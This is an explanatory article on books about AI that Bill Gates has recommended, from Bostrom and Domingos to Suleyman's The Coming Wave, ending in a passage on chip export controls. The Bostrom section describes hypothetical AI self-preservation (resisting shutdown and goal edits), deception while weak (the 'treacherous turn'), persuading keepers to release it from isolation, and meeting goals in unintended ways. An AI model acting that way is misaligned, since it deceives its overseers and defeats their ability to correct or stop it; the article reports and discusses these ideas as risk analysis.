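# Bill Gates's recommended books on artificial intelligence, including Mustafa Suleyman's "The Coming Wave"

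## Gates's reading lists and his first AI choices: "Superintelligence" and "The Master Algorithm"

Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft and the Gates Foundation, has recommended books on artificial intelligence (AI) since 2015, some on his blog and others in conversation at conferences. His best-known recommendation is Mustafa Suleyman's *The Coming Wave* (2023). In December 2024 he called it the book he recommends "more than any other on AI", a line quoted in Slashdot's *Bill Gates Recommends Four Books That 'Make Sense of the World'*. His recommendations are sometimes statements of what he believes, as journalists often assume, but much depends on where he made them and whether he gave a reason.

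Gates's blog, GatesNotes, dates from January 2010. He posts book reviews there through the year and usually two short reading lists, one for the summer and one for the year-end holidays. He likes to give each list a theme. The theme of his four holiday books in 2024 was "making sense of the world around you", according to Fortune (2024). For the November 2025 list, he picked books that each explain "how something important really works", according to Kirkus Reviews.

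Gates's blog, GatesNotes, had almost nothing on AI in its early years. The news site Quartz sorted by hand all 186 books it found there, and the World Economic Forum's *Here are all the books Bill Gates has recommended* reprinted the tally. Seventeen were by the energy scholar Vaclav Smil. Quartz listed six titles under "big technology and invention": two on the electricity grid and one each on industrial materials, steam power, the Panama Canal and the shipping container. Quartz left out Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) and Pedro Domingos's *The Master Algorithm* (2015) because Gates had recommended them only in interviews. Neither was on his five-book summer list, which *Bill Gates Thinks You Should Read These 5 Books This Summer* (Huddleston, 2016) reported two weeks before he named them both on stage. He didn't add them to his year-end list either, which *Bill Gates' Must-Read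 Books for 2016* (Darrow, 2016) covered that December.

### How much an endorsement reveals

A full review on GatesNotes is the best evidence of what Gates thinks of a book, because he has room to explain the author's case, pick out what he finds useful and object to the rest. He was mostly critical of Matt Ridley's *The Rational Optimist*, for example, but Quartz still counts it among its 186. A list entry is shorter, and may be only a few sentences praising a book he has chosen for general readers to take on holiday.

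Both kinds of text are mostly favourable. The Rumpus (2016), summarising a New York Times article by Katherine Rosman, noted that Gates rarely posts negative reviews because he sees no point in explaining why people shouldn't bother with a book. He also finishes nearly every book he starts, so a book's absence from GatesNotes could mean either that he never opened it or that he read it all and disliked it.

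Promotional endorsements contain much less. Bostrom's own Future of Humanity Institute quoted Gates on its page for *Superintelligence* as saying "I highly recommend this book," without giving a reason. The quote closely matches something Gates said at a conference in March 2015, so it may well be the same remark rather than a separate endorsement. The Bookclubs page for Domingos's *The Master Algorithm* begins its description with "Recommended by Bill Gates." The commercial motive is plain enough, since a recommendation from Gates can cause a visible jump in sales.

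When Gates talks about a book on stage, he uses his own words, and an interviewer can press him for a reason. But he is speaking off the cuff, and most people see only the parts a reporter selected. These limits apply to everything he said about *Superintelligence* and *The Master Algorithm* in 2015 and 2016.

### What Gates said, 2013–2016

On 1 June 2016 Bill and Melinda Gates appeared at the technology news site Recode's annual Code Conference, mainly to talk about philanthropy. Quartz's *Bill Gates says these are the two books we should all read* reports that he also recommended Bostrom's and Domingos's books to anyone who wanted to understand AI. He called the field "the most exciting thing going on" and "the holy grail" of computer science. Melinda Gates added that she could tell what was on her husband's mind from his book bag, and that lately "there have been a lot of AI books".

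Gates also worried that advanced robots would eliminate jobs and that people might fail to keep control of the machines, according to Tech Monitor. Slashdot's *Bill Gates: AI Is The 'Holy Grail'*, which summarizes an account from the news site Mashable, mentions that he planned to talk with others about the control question and pointed to work at Stanford. In these reports, Gates does not explain what either author argues or why he paired their books.

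Gates had recommended Bostrom more than a year earlier, and his concern seems to have grown quickly before that. Emerj's *All Bill Gates' Artificial Intelligence Quotes*, a chronological list of his remarks, begins with an Australian television appearance in May 2013. He thought human-like AI was possible but would take "at least five times as long as Ray Kurzweil says". Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, expected human-level AI by 2029, so Gates's joke, taken literally, pointed to the 2090s. Gates expected climate change and other problems to come first.

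*Superintelligence* came out in 2014. In an interview with Levy (2015) on 21 January 2015, *Bill Gates on Mobile Banking, Connecting the World and AI*, Gates distinguished the loss of jobs, which he thought could become dramatic within 20 to 30 years, from the longer-term problem of a "strong AI" that controls resources and has goals "somehow conflicting with the goals of human systems". He thought both deserved study. He did not want to "stop things or slow things down", yet he placed himself nearer to Elon Musk and Bill Joy than to Google. This is an odd combination because Joy, a computer scientist, was known for a 2000 essay urging people to give up some lines of research altogether.

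A week later, on 28 January, Gates took questions on the discussion site Reddit. A user asked how great an existential threat machine superintelligence posed and whether encrypting all internet traffic would help. Gates did not address encryption. Quartz's *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking* quotes his reply: "I am in the camp that is concerned about super intelligence." He said machines would first do many jobs without being superintelligent, which should be good if people managed it well, but a few decades later their intelligence would be strong enough to worry about. Engadget's *Bill Gates doesn't get why we're not worried about super intelligent AI* (2015) reported the answer the same day. Business Insider's *Bill Gates thinks super machines could eventually become smarter than humans* describes Gates as "super concerned about artificial intelligence", although he had used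 "super" to describe the intelligence, not his concern.

That article also quotes a more useful exchange with Ina Fried of Recode, in which Gates thought the jobs problem ought to be solvable because its cause is "an embarrassment of riches". He was less sure about the problem of greater-than-human intelligence, and said he would be interested to spend time with people who think they know how to avoid it.

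On 29 March, Gates shared a panel with Musk and Robin Li, the head of the search company Baidu, at the Boao Forum, a yearly meeting of business and political leaders in China. *Bill Gates and Elon Musk on the "Huge Challenge" of Artificial Intelligence*, from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), reports that Gates took the danger of AI as seriously as Musk did and would "highly recommend" *Superintelligence*. He asked of people who dismiss the subject, "How can they not see what a huge challenge this is?"

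He also praised research on the problem. Tegmark (2015), in *Gates & Musk discuss AI*, was pleased that Gates had called the Future of Life Institute's new Musk-funded programme on beneficial AI "absolutely fantastic". In a report from the same day, *Tech tycoons' take on innovation in BFA* (Liu, 2015), Gates merely approves of Musk's investment in "the development of AI". This is probably the same remark, with the emphasis on beneficial AI lost in translation.

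### Bostrom: solve control first

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. He defines superintelligence as an intellect that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual work. He opens the book by comparing humans with other animals. Some animals have stronger muscles or sharper claws, but humans dominate the planet because of what their brains can do, and a machine with a better brain might come to dominate humans.

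Whether that would be bad depends on the machine's goals, and Bostrom argues that intelligence does not determine them. He calls this the orthogonality thesis. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and in principle almost any level of that skill can be combined with almost any goal. His usual example is a system whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It could understand human morality in detail and still have no reason to act on it.

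Bostrom then argues that very different final goals call for many of the same intermediate steps, an idea he calls instrumental convergence. A machine that has been switched off can't make paperclips, prove theorems or cure patients. So nearly any goal gives a capable planner a reason to resist shutdown, stop people from editing the goal, improve its own abilities and acquire resources, even if it has no hatred of people or instinct for survival.

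The next part of the case is about time. Bostrom writes the speed of improvement as a ratio:

dI/dt = O / R

Here I is the system's intelligence, O is the effort and skill going into improving it ("optimization power"), and R is how hard the system is to improve ("recalcitrance"). O depends on human engineers until the system does most of the work of improving itself, after which O grows with I. If O is proportional to I and R stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially; if R falls as I rises, growth is faster still. At the extreme, Bostrom considers a rise from roughly human ability to far beyond it within days or even hours, which would leave no time to notice a mistake and agree on a remedy. Bostrom has no measurement of how R behaves, so the equation can't predict how fast intelligence would grow.

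Testing the system while it is still weak may not show how it will behave later. A weak system with bad goals would do best to cooperate until it is strong enough to stop. Bostrom calls this change in behaviour the treacherous turn.

The remaining question is how to make sure that a very capable AI does what people want and stays correctable, which Bostrom calls the control problem. He divides the possible solutions into limiting what the system can do, for instance by isolating it from the outside world, and shaping its goals. He finds weaknesses in every method. Isolation fails if the system can persuade its keepers to release it, and a system can meet its stated goal in a way nobody intended, as when a machine told to make people smile paralyses their faces into grins. He concludes that people have to solve the problem before they build the first superintelligence, since it might block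 any later correction. The Financial Times' *Artificial intelligence: can we control it?* (2016) quotes his comparison of humanity to "small children playing with a bomb".

Bostrom allows that superintelligence may be decades away but holds that the control problem could take as long to solve, so the many critics who replied that the AI of the day was far too limited to worry about missed his argument. A stronger objection is that the takeoff may not be fast, or that real systems may not pursue one fixed goal as single-mindedly as the paperclip machine does. Without those assumptions, people might get several chances to correct their mistakes, and the case for solving everything in advance is much weaker.

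### Domingos: one learner from five schools

*The Master Algorithm* is by Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington. It is mostly an introduction to machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs improve from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Domingos divides the field into five schools, which he calls "tribes".

| School | Source of its ideas | Main method | What it handles best |
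|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolists | Logic | Working back from facts to rules that would explain them | Combining pieces of knowledge |
| Connectionists | Neuroscience | Adjusting the connections in an artificial neural network to reduce its errors | Finding which part of a system caused an error |
| Evolutionaries | Biology | Varying programs and keeping the fittest | Discovering a system's structure |
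| Bayesians | Statistics | Updating probabilities as evidence arrives | Uncertainty |
| Analogizers | Psychology | Comparing new cases with remembered ones | Judging similarity |

Domingos hypothesizes that a single learner could do what all five do and, given enough data, derive any knowledge the data contain. Part of his evidence comes from an experiment in which researchers rerouted the nerves from a ferret's eyes to the part of its brain that normally handles hearing. That part learned to see, which suggests that the whole brain uses one general learning procedure.

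His own candidate builds on Markov logic, a method he developed with Matthew Richardson that attaches a weight to each logical rule. The probability of a possible state of the world, x, is

P(x) = (1/Z) exp(Σ wᵢ nᵢ(x))

where nᵢ(x) is the number of cases in which rule i holds, wᵢ is that rule's weight and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. With positive weights, a state that breaks a rule becomes less likely but not impossible. The rules come from the symbolists and the probabilities from the Bayesians; evolutionary search proposes new rules, and a connectionist method tunes the weights. Domingos presents the result as unfinished. The large language models that followed owe far more to the connectionists alone than to any such merger.

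Domingos argues that computers will not take over the world because they are products of engineering, not evolution, and so have no will of their own. In his account, every learning algorithm has a part that searches for solutions and a part that scores them, and people write the scoring part. He worries more about criminals using AI, people handing over decisions too readily, and machines that deliver what someone asked for instead of what they wanted. In an interview reported by Técnico's *Pedro Domingos is one of the authors recommended by Bill Gates*, he reversed the usual fear, saying that computers are too stupid and have already taken over the world.

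### Two books that cannot both be right about danger

Domingos's point about wills doesn't really answer Bostrom's argument. Bostrom's paperclip machine needs only a goal that somebody gave it and the competence to pursue it, not a will in the evolved, animal sense. It avoids shutdown because shutdown would mean fewer paperclips. Domingos's better reply is that if people write the score, they can write limits into it. Bostrom would answer that writing those limits correctly is the control problem, and Domingos partly concedes this when he worries about machines that take requests too literally.

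Domingos and Bostrom disagree mainly about what happens after a mistake. Domingos expects errors that people can find and fix, largely by making machines smarter. That remedy is incompatible with Bostrom's warning that a smarter machine with the wrong goal is the worst case, and that people might not get a chance to correct the first serious error.

Gates could still recommend both books without contradicting himself if he meant "The Master Algorithm" as a guide to how the technology works and "Superintelligence" as a guide to why it might go wrong. Domingos says his book reached Gates through a recommendation from a Microsoft director, which also suggests that it was passed along simply as a good introduction.

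Gates's own remarks on risk follow Bostrom. The "strong AI" he described in the Levy interview, with its resources and conflicting goals, is close to Bostrom's idea of instrumental convergence. At Davos in January 2016, he again raised the possibility that AI would not share human goals, but said this was not yet pressing. At Boao, he repeated Bostrom's argument about speed, saying that people run "a general purpose learning algorithm" on a slow biological computer with little memory, and that a machine would reach "a superhuman level almost as soon as that algorithm is implanted in silicon". He left out the treacherous turn and did not adopt the practical conclusion that control should come before capability. He praised safety research but opposed slowing down, and Quartz noted in 2016 that he had not signed the open letter on AI that Bostrom and Stephen Hawking had signed.

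Gates's remarks show less of Domingos's influence. He used the phrase "general purpose learning algorithm", which resembles the Master Algorithm, about six months before Domingos's book came out. His excitement at the Code Conference fits the book's mood, but his life in software is probably enough to explain it. He did not mention the five schools in the reported remarks, and his worry about keeping humans in control conflicts with Domingos's confidence that machines will never want control. In a March 2023 essay, Gates listed *Superintelligence*, but not *The Master Algorithm*, among the books that had shaped his thinking about AI's risks. By August 2026, in Axios' *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition* (2026), he counted AI control among the dangers already "flashing either yellow or red".

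## Books on weapons, brains, companions and schools, 2018–2024

Between 2018 and 2024 Gates recommended at least five more books that deal with AI, and he reviewed most of them, so his reasons are easier to find than they were for Bostrom and Domingos. Time's *Bill Gates best books 2018* (2018) lists Paul Scharre's *Army of None* and Yuval Noah Harari's *21 Lessons for the 21st Century* among his five holiday picks that year. GeekWire's *Bill Gates holiday book list includes a brain booster* reported that his 2021 list included Jeff Hawkins's *A Thousand Brains* and Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*. He recommended Salman Khan's *Brave New Words* more casually, promoting it on social media in May 2024 and giving the publisher a few lines of praise, according to Business Insider's *Bill Gates thinks you should read this new book* (2024).

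### Scharre: who decides to fire

Scharre served four combat tours in Iraq and Afghanistan and later led the Pentagon group that drafted US policy on autonomous weapons. In *Army of None*, he classifies weapons by what a person does while the machine searches for a target, chooses it and fires. With a human in the loop, the machine can search and aim, but a person has to approve the attack. With a human on the loop, the machine attacks on its own while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, which Welsh (2018) calls "off the loop", nobody can step in before the machine fires.

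Scharre has no objection to the US Navy's Aegis system, which can shoot down incoming missiles by itself while its crew keeps the power to override it. If an enemy fires 50 missiles at a ship at once, nobody has time to approve each shot. But supervision helps only if the crew can spot a mistake in time. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries, which have a comparable automatic mode, shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. Israel's Harpy drone needs no supervision as it circles over an area, searches for enemy radars and dives into one without human approval.

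Supporters of autonomous weapons expect them to spare civilians as well as react quickly. In his review of *Army of None*, Gates quotes robotics experts from the book who say that such weapons "wouldn't seek revenge" or get angry or scared. Carvin (2018), in *War Machines*, recalls a similar hope from 1877, when Richard Gatling defended his machine gun as a way to replace 100 riflemen and so reduce the number of men hurt. Machine guns went on to kill enormous numbers of soldiers in the First World War.

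Scharre bases his main argument for human judgment on an incident in Afghanistan. A girl of five or six walked towards his unit with two goats, apparently herding them but actually spotting for Taliban fighters. The laws of war would have allowed the soldiers to shoot her, he says, but it would have been wrong, and they didn't. A robot sniper that strictly followed the law might have fired as soon as it detected her radio.

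A hostile reader on Goodreads answered with the My Lai massacre, in which American soldiers killed hundreds of Vietnamese villagers. This is a fair objection to relying on stories of restraint, but it doesn't address Scharre's worry about scale. Unlike one soldier's bad judgment, which does damage in one place, a software flaw is in every copy of the weapon. Two opposing systems could also set each other off faster than anyone could intervene.

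Campaigners want a treaty banning fully autonomous weapons, but Scharre doubts it would work. Countries that signed would have to trust their rivals to comply, and inspectors could hardly check, since the difference between a supervised drone and an autonomous one may be only a software update. He has more hope for a ban limited to weapons that target people, for non-binding rules that make accidental clashes between machines less likely, and for a principle in the laws of war that requires human involvement in lethal force.

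Gates wrote that he couldn't recommend Scharre's book highly enough, after finding an earlier one on the subject dry and outdated. He describes the benefits of autonomy and Scharre's objections at similar length but takes no position on a ban. "There are no easy answers here," he writes, though he agrees that people have to guard against being seduced by the speed and precision of machines. His one recommendation is that many experts and citizens around the world, not only military planners and programmers, should help decide where to draw the lines, but he doesn't say where he would draw them. The question was still open in March 2026, when another Goodreads reader took up the book because of a dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the Pentagon over keeping humans in the loop.

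### Harari: work, data and power

Harari, a historian, covers subjects from terrorism to meditation in *21 Lessons for the 21st Century*, and AI matters most in the early chapters. He expects machines to compete with people at mental work as well as physical work. In the past, workers who lost jobs on farms could move to factories, and later to shops and offices. Harari doubts that enough workers could retrain this time, because the new jobs would demand more skill and keep changing. The economy might not even need them as customers. Publishers Weekly highlights his thought experiment in which a mining company sells iron to a robot maker, which sells robots back to the mining company.

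Harari is just as worried about data, which he expects to become the most important asset, as land and then machinery were before it. Whoever holds enough data about people's bodies and behaviour could predict what they will do and manipulate them. AI could also remove an old weakness of dictatorships. The Soviet Union gathered far more information in Moscow than its planners could use, but a modern state with AI might be able to use that much. Harari thinks robots are dangerous because they will obey even a tyrant's orders, and he doesn't expect them to rebel.

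In *What Are the Biggest Problems Facing Us in the 21st Century?*, a New York Times review of Harari's *21 Lessons for the 21st Century*, Gates (2018) praised the book but objected to several chapters. According to the copy on the book's Goodreads page, he doubted that data would replace land. He argued that land will stay valuable in a world of nearly 10 billion people, and that data on how to grow food or produce energy will become widely available, so the advantage will go to those who know what to do with it. That is a reasonable answer about wealth, but Harari fears the use of personal data, which can help manipulate voters in a way that data on crop yields cannot.

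On privacy, Gates wanted Harari to distinguish shopping histories from medical records, because different organisations collect them under different safeguards. The distinction is useful where those safeguards hold, but less so where a government can demand both kinds of data. Gates's review doesn't mention Harari's discussion of digital dictatorships.

Gates was most interested in what happens if things go well. If science gives most people long, healthy lives and many no longer need to work, "what reason will we have to get up in the morning?" He thought neither Harari nor anyone else had a satisfying answer, and he proposed no policy.

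### Hawkins: intelligence without drives

Jeff Hawkins co-invented the PalmPilot, an early handheld computer, and Gates got to know him in the 1990s. In 2005 Hawkins founded Numenta, a company that studies the brain in order to improve machine learning. Hawkins's *A Thousand Brains* is about the neocortex, the outer layer that makes up about 70 percent of the human brain. In the 1970s the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that the neocortex looks much the same everywhere because every part does the same job and only the connections differ. Similar tissue would then produce vision when connected to the eyes and hearing when connected to the ears. Domingos relied on the same idea when he cited the rewired ferrets. Mountcastle could not say what that job was.

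Hawkins thinks the neocortex builds models. It consists of cortical columns, strips of tissue about as wide as a strand of spaghetti, and he estimates that there are roughly 150,000 of them. He proposes that each column learns its own models of many objects.

When a fingertip touches a coffee cup, the column that receives its signals may register a smooth, curved edge, which could belong to many things. The column keeps track of where on the object the finger is, using what Hawkins calls a reference frame, a kind of grid attached to the object. When the finger moves, the column predicts what it should feel at the new location, and the result counts for or against the object being a cup. Columns for the other fingers and for the eyes do the same, so the brain has thousands of models of one cup. The columns then vote. Chace, in *A new theory of intelligence*, describes perception in this theory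 as the consensus they reach, with no central control room. Voting explains why a person can recognise a cup by grasping it once with the whole hand but has to feel around with a single finger.

Hawkins extends reference frames to abstract subjects such as democracy and mathematics, and describes thinking as movement through these frames. Much of this is still hypothesis. A neuroscientist reviewing the book on Goodreads found it a good summary but wanted to know how the voting works, and complained that Hawkins presents older ideas as his own.

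Hawkins concludes from the theory that machine intelligence poses no existential risk in itself, although people could misuse it. He argues that hunger, fear and the urge to reproduce come from older parts of the brain, while the neocortex only models the world. A machine built on the same principles as the neocortex would therefore have no drives of its own, such as a desire to survive or take over. It also couldn't become superintelligent overnight, because learning about the world takes experiments, and thinking faster doesn't make most experiments run faster.

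Hawkins accepts, however, that a useful machine needs goals and that its designers have to supply them. Bostrom thinks such goals are enough to give a capable machine a reason to resist shutdown. Hawkins's prediction that AI would not become truly intelligent without something like reference frames has also held up badly, since large language models have become extremely capable without anyone building such frames in.

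Gates told readers that Hawkins's book has "tantalizing clues about the future of intelligent machines". Grossman (2021), in *Here's What Bill Gates Thinks You Should Read This Year*, quotes his cooler remark that Hawkins makes "modest progress in suggesting the structure of the brain", which she took as high praise for work on such a hard problem. Both comments are about the science, and neither endorses the claim that AI is safe. When Gates named the book alongside *Superintelligence* in his March 2023 essay, he added that he didn't agree with everything the authors said and that they didn't agree with each other. *The Gates Foundation backs an AI wildcard* (Quach, 2024) reported that the foundation had later awarded Numenta $2.7 million to test Hawkins's approach.

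### Ishiguro: a friend for a sick child

Gates did accept one of Hawkins's conclusions in his review of *Klara and the Sun*, a novel from the same list. Its narrator, Klara, is an "artificial friend," a robot that keeps a 14-year-old girl named Josie company. Many children in this future have such robots because they take their lessons at home on screens. Parents can have their children genetically "lifted" to make them smarter, but the procedure is risky and has made Josie ill. As she gets worse, her mother considers having Klara imitate Josie in a replica of her body if she dies. Much of the novel is about whether a good enough imitation would leave anything out.

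Gates's review, *A thought-provoking tale of friendship and robots* (2021), is mostly about which parts might come true. He thought fairly good companion robots could emerge within a decade, and he was especially interested in robots for older people. Loneliness raises their risk of an early death and pets help, and he wrote that a robot like Klara would be "the next step up from that". He didn't discuss what a child might lose by growing up with an artificial friend, or suggest rules for companies that sell such robots. By 2026, though, AI companions had become one of his worries.

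He also wondered whether people would come to treat such robots as more than technology. Gates was inclined to see them as machines, "no matter how intelligent and human-like they become", and he agreed with Hawkins that nobody need feel bad about switching one off. Hawkins believes that machines that work like brains will be conscious, but that without drives such as a fear of death they have no stake in staying switched on. Gates granted that other people might see it differently in future. Grossberg (2022), in *Billionaire blogger Bill Gates gives a thumbs up*, pointed out that some readers would find a question about rights in the novel, namely what people would owe an AI that had become a person.

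At the end of the review, Gates quotes Klara's belief that she "gave good service and prevented Josie from becoming lonely", and says it was refreshing to read about robots that improve people's lives. His account is noticeably more cheerful than the book. He doesn't mention that Josie has by then recovered and gone to college, and that Klara is sitting in a yard for discarded machines.

### Khan: a tutor for every student

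Salman Khan runs Khan Academy, a non-profit that offers free lessons online. He told Gates in episode 2 of the podcast *Unconfuse Me with Bill Gates* that its story began in 2004, when he was a hedge fund analyst in Boston and relatives visited from New Orleans. He started tutoring a young cousin in maths, and other relatives soon wanted help too.

In *Brave New Words*, Salman Khan argues for giving every student an AI tutor. In 1984 the psychologist Benjamin Bloom reported that students with a personal tutor scored about two standard deviations higher than students in ordinary classes, enough to lift an average student above about 98 percent of the class. Later studies of human tutoring have mostly found much smaller gains, and providing a human tutor for everyone is expensive. Khan argues that language models can make tutoring cheap. His organisation's tutor, Khanmigo, is meant to ask guiding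 questions instead of handing over answers. A 2024 review of the book in LSE Review of Books describes his hope that tutors will also contact students first, with questions suited to each of them. Khan wants to keep human teachers, with the AI taking over some of their planning and marking. It could also show them how a student had worked on an essay, which would make cheating harder.

Random House's *Brave New Words* page quotes Gates calling the book "a timely masterclass" and saying that nobody has thought more about these issues than Khan. Gates endorses Khan's expertise more than any particular claim, and he was not a neutral judge, since his foundation had funded Khan Academy for years. Garlikov (2026), in *Review of Brave new words*, also found the book worth reading, but partly for the ideas readers get when they think Khan is wrong or incomplete.

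### Particular uses, not loss of control

Most of these books are about a particular use of AI, such as firing a weapon, keeping a child company or teaching maths. The dangers they describe come mainly from people who use the machines badly or trust them too much. Scharre does include a chapter on superintelligence, and Hawkins includes one on existential risk, but Hawkins dismisses the danger.

Gates's interest seems to have shifted in the same direction. In his *Army of None* review he recalled the old stories in which robots become self-aware and threaten humanity, and wrote, "I don't lose any sleep worrying about this scenario." In 2015 he could not understand why people were not concerned about superintelligence. These views are compatible, since Bostrom's machine doesn't need to be self-aware to be dangerous. But in 2018 he wanted people to spend more time on the good and bad effects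 of recent progress in AI, and his example was weapons that armies were already developing.

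## The argument of "The Coming Wave": can powerful technology be contained?

*The Coming Wave* (2023), which Mustafa Suleyman wrote with the British writer and publisher Michael Bhaskar, is the book on AI that Gates recommends above all others. It covers AI as a whole rather than one use of it, along with synthetic biology, the design and manufacture of DNA and living things. Suleyman mostly asks how a society can keep control of powerful tools that almost anyone will be able to get, whereas Bostrom asked how people could control a machine more capable than themselves.

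Suleyman co-founded DeepMind in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. Two years later, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players of the board game Go. Suleyman co-founded a second company, Inflection AI, in 2022. After the book came out, he joined Microsoft, which Gates co-founded, and he has run Microsoft AI since March 2024.

### Why useful technologies spread

Suleyman starts from history. People want a useful tool, so makers find ways to produce it more cheaply, and then more people want it, which results in what he calls proliferation. In *Containment for AI*, an essay restating the book's case, Suleyman (2024) gives the example of the printing press, of which Europe had one in the 1440s and around 1,000 some 50 years later. Carl Benz had sold only 69 cars eight years after inventing his first practical one, but a little over a century later there were more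 than two billion internal combustion engines.

Inventors lose control as their inventions spread. In a book extract that Rowe (2025) published in *FROM THE PAGE*, Suleyman writes that Thomas Edison wanted the phonograph to record people's thoughts and help the blind, and was horrified that most buyers just wanted music. Other unintended consequences cause harm, and Suleyman calls these "revenge effects". For example, overusing antibiotics makes them less effective.

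Suleyman's remedy is containment, the ability to "control, limit, and, if need be, close down technologies" at any stage. The word recalls American policy towards the Soviet Union. He told Axios (*AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman*, 2023) that controlling technology will take the same kind of long-range plan, though he doesn't regard technology as a Soviet-style enemy.

The record of attempts to contain technology is discouraging. The Ottoman Empire tried to ban printing, and Japan's Tokugawa rulers resisted most foreign technology, but neither effort lasted. Nuclear weapons come closest to an exception, but even there Suleyman points to thousands of remaining warheads and a long list of accidents and near misses.

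Suleyman's history is somewhat circular, however, because he draws heavily on a list of 24 "general-purpose technologies", and a technology gets onto such a list partly by spreading widely. In *AI's Wave*, a 2024 review, Mitcham and Fuchs add that historians of technology would find the wave metaphor simplistic. Still, Suleyman needs only the weaker claim that cheap, useful tools usually spread, which is hard to dispute.

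### Four features that make control harder

Suleyman thinks AI and synthetic biology will be harder to hold back than earlier technologies because they share four features.

The first is asymmetry, which means that a small group can do what once took an army or a state. In 2022 Ukrainian volunteers with cheap drones helped stall a much larger Russian force. The second is hyper-evolution, or very fast improvement. Boston's online summary of *The Coming Wave* cites the cost of sequencing a human genome, which fell from $1 billion in 2003 to under $1,000 in 2022.

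Suleyman calls a technology "omni-use" when it can serve a huge range of purposes, good and bad. Researchers who used AI to look for medicines once set their system to look for poisons instead, and within six hours it had suggested some 40,000 toxic molecules. The last feature is autonomy, which means that a system can act without approval at each step. Such a system may do things its makers did not plan and cannot explain.

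Each feature weakens a different kind of control. Police can watch a few dangerous groups, but not everyone with a laptop. Laws take years to write, and banning a tool with many uses also takes away its benefits. An autonomous system may cause harm even when its user behaves well. Nuclear weapons, by contrast, need rare material and large facilities and have very few uses, which helps explain why states have restricted them better than most technologies.

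### Why nobody stops

Suleyman also thinks the people who could slow down have strong reasons to keep going. States fear falling behind. For example, more than 280 million people, mostly in Asia, watched AlphaGo's 2016 match, and commentators called the match China's "Sputnik moment". China later announced a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Scientists build their careers on publishing, so new methods become public. Companies could make a great deal of money from AI, which the accounting firm PwC estimated could add $15.7 trillion to the world economy by 2030. Suleyman also points to ego, because researchers want to be first.

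Suleyman sees need behind this as well as greed and vanity. Ageing societies will need new technology to maintain their living standards, and any serious response to climate change will require it too. He therefore rejects a general halt to development, which he thinks would lead to stagnation and eventually collapse.

### Catastrophe or surveillance

Suleyman believes that only states have the authority to contain a technology, but that many are already short of money and public trust, and that the coming wave will weaken them further. His example is WannaCry, a 2017 cyberattack that disrupted British hospitals using a hacking tool leaked from the US National Security Agency. A weapon built by one of the strongest states had harmed an ally's public services. If AI also destroys many jobs, income tax receipts will fall just as more people need support.

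Catastrophe could come from misuse, such as a terrorist releasing an engineered virus, or from an accident, such as a laboratory letting one escape. Boston's summary includes a 2014 US risk assessment that put the chance of a major laboratory leak over ten years at 91 percent, and of a resulting pandemic at 27 percent.

A frightened government could try to prevent this by watching everyone. If one person can make a pathogen in a garage, reliable prevention means monitoring every garage. AI makes that monitoring affordable, which is the same change Harari thought would help dictatorships. Suleyman thinks the result could be more oppressive than any past dictatorship. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist quoted in *Praise for The Coming Wave*, describes the two dangers as "accessible catastrophe" and "omnipresent surveillance". Suleyman calls the way between them the narrow path.

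### From "not possible" to "must be possible"

The first chapter is titled "Containment Is Not Possible" and the thirteenth "Containment Must Be Possible". The first title reflects a judgment, drawn from history and incentives, that technologies spread when left alone. The second expresses a need, because Suleyman finds catastrophe, surveillance and stagnation all unacceptable. That need doesn't make containment achievable, so the argument depends on whether his proposals could work.

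In *The Coming Wave book review*, Gregory objects that the meaning of "containment" changes over the course of the book. He reads it at the start as getting rid of a technology, which never works, and at the end as something close to regulation, which often does. Guns, cars and electrical wiring all cause fewer deaths because of rules. The objection is partly unfair, since Suleyman's early definition already includes control and limits. But the historical failures he cites are mostly attempts to keep a technology out altogether, so they are little evidence about milder measures.

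Suleyman's best answer is that rules for cars improved through decades of fatal accidents. A society can learn that way when each accident kills a few people, but it might not get a second chance after an engineered pandemic.

He proposes ten steps and asks readers to picture them as circles widening from engineers to the public.

| Step | What it involves |
|---|---|
| 1. Safety | An "Apollo program" of research on AI and biosafety, a required share of company research budgets, and a dependable off switch |
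| 2. Audits | Outside access to AI systems, and deliberate attacks on them to find weaknesses |
| 3. Choke points | Limits at stages of the supply chain that a few firms hold, such as advanced chips |
| 4. Makers | Critics who help to build the technology instead of only commenting on it |
| 5. Businesses | Company structures that join profit to a social purpose |
| 6. Governments | More technical staff, licences for the most capable systems, and taxes on capital and automation to help pay for retraining and welfare |
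| 7. Alliances | Treaties, and an international body to audit AI |
| 8. Culture | Open reporting of failures, and less haste to publish |
| 9. Movements | Public pressure on everyone above |
| 10. Coherence | Making the other nine support one another |

Suleyman doesn't think any one of these is enough, including regulation, the answer he says almost everyone gives him.

### How limits on chips are meant to buy time

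The third step is the easiest to test, because governments have tried it. Developers train leading AI models on many thousands of specialised chips. Nvidia designs most of these chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. TSMC depends on extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits. Only the Dutch firm ASML makes those machines, as ICLE, a law and economics research centre, notes. A government that restricts any of these stages affects everyone who needs the chips.

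A lab with fewer chips can still make progress, but more slowly. Suppose the computing power needed for a given ability halves every year as methods improve. A lab with a quarter of its rival's chips would reach that ability two years later. Regulators could use those two years to set up audits, and security teams could fix the weaknesses found using the more advanced model. Mitcham and Fuchs quote Suleyman's view that "buying time in an era of hyperevolution is invaluable".

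In September 2023, Suleyman went beyond delay and proposed that the United States allow Nvidia's AI chips only to buyers who agree to use them ethically, according to OODA Loop's *Are Computer Chip-based Chokepoints the Future of AI Compute* (2023). This would use chips to enforce standards on all buyers, regardless of nationality.

The US export controls that began in 2022 have had a different purpose. They are aimed mainly at China, and Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) describes the goal as slowing Chinese AI and giving the United States more time to advance its own. If the United States uses that time to race ahead, the controls don't give anyone more time to work on safety. Suleyman listed this kind of rivalry among the forces that make containment difficult.

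Export controls on chips also have gaps. Fortune (2023) described Chinese companies rushing to buy billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips before new limits took effect. Other chips entered China illegally, and Chinese labs could also rent computing power from data centres abroad.

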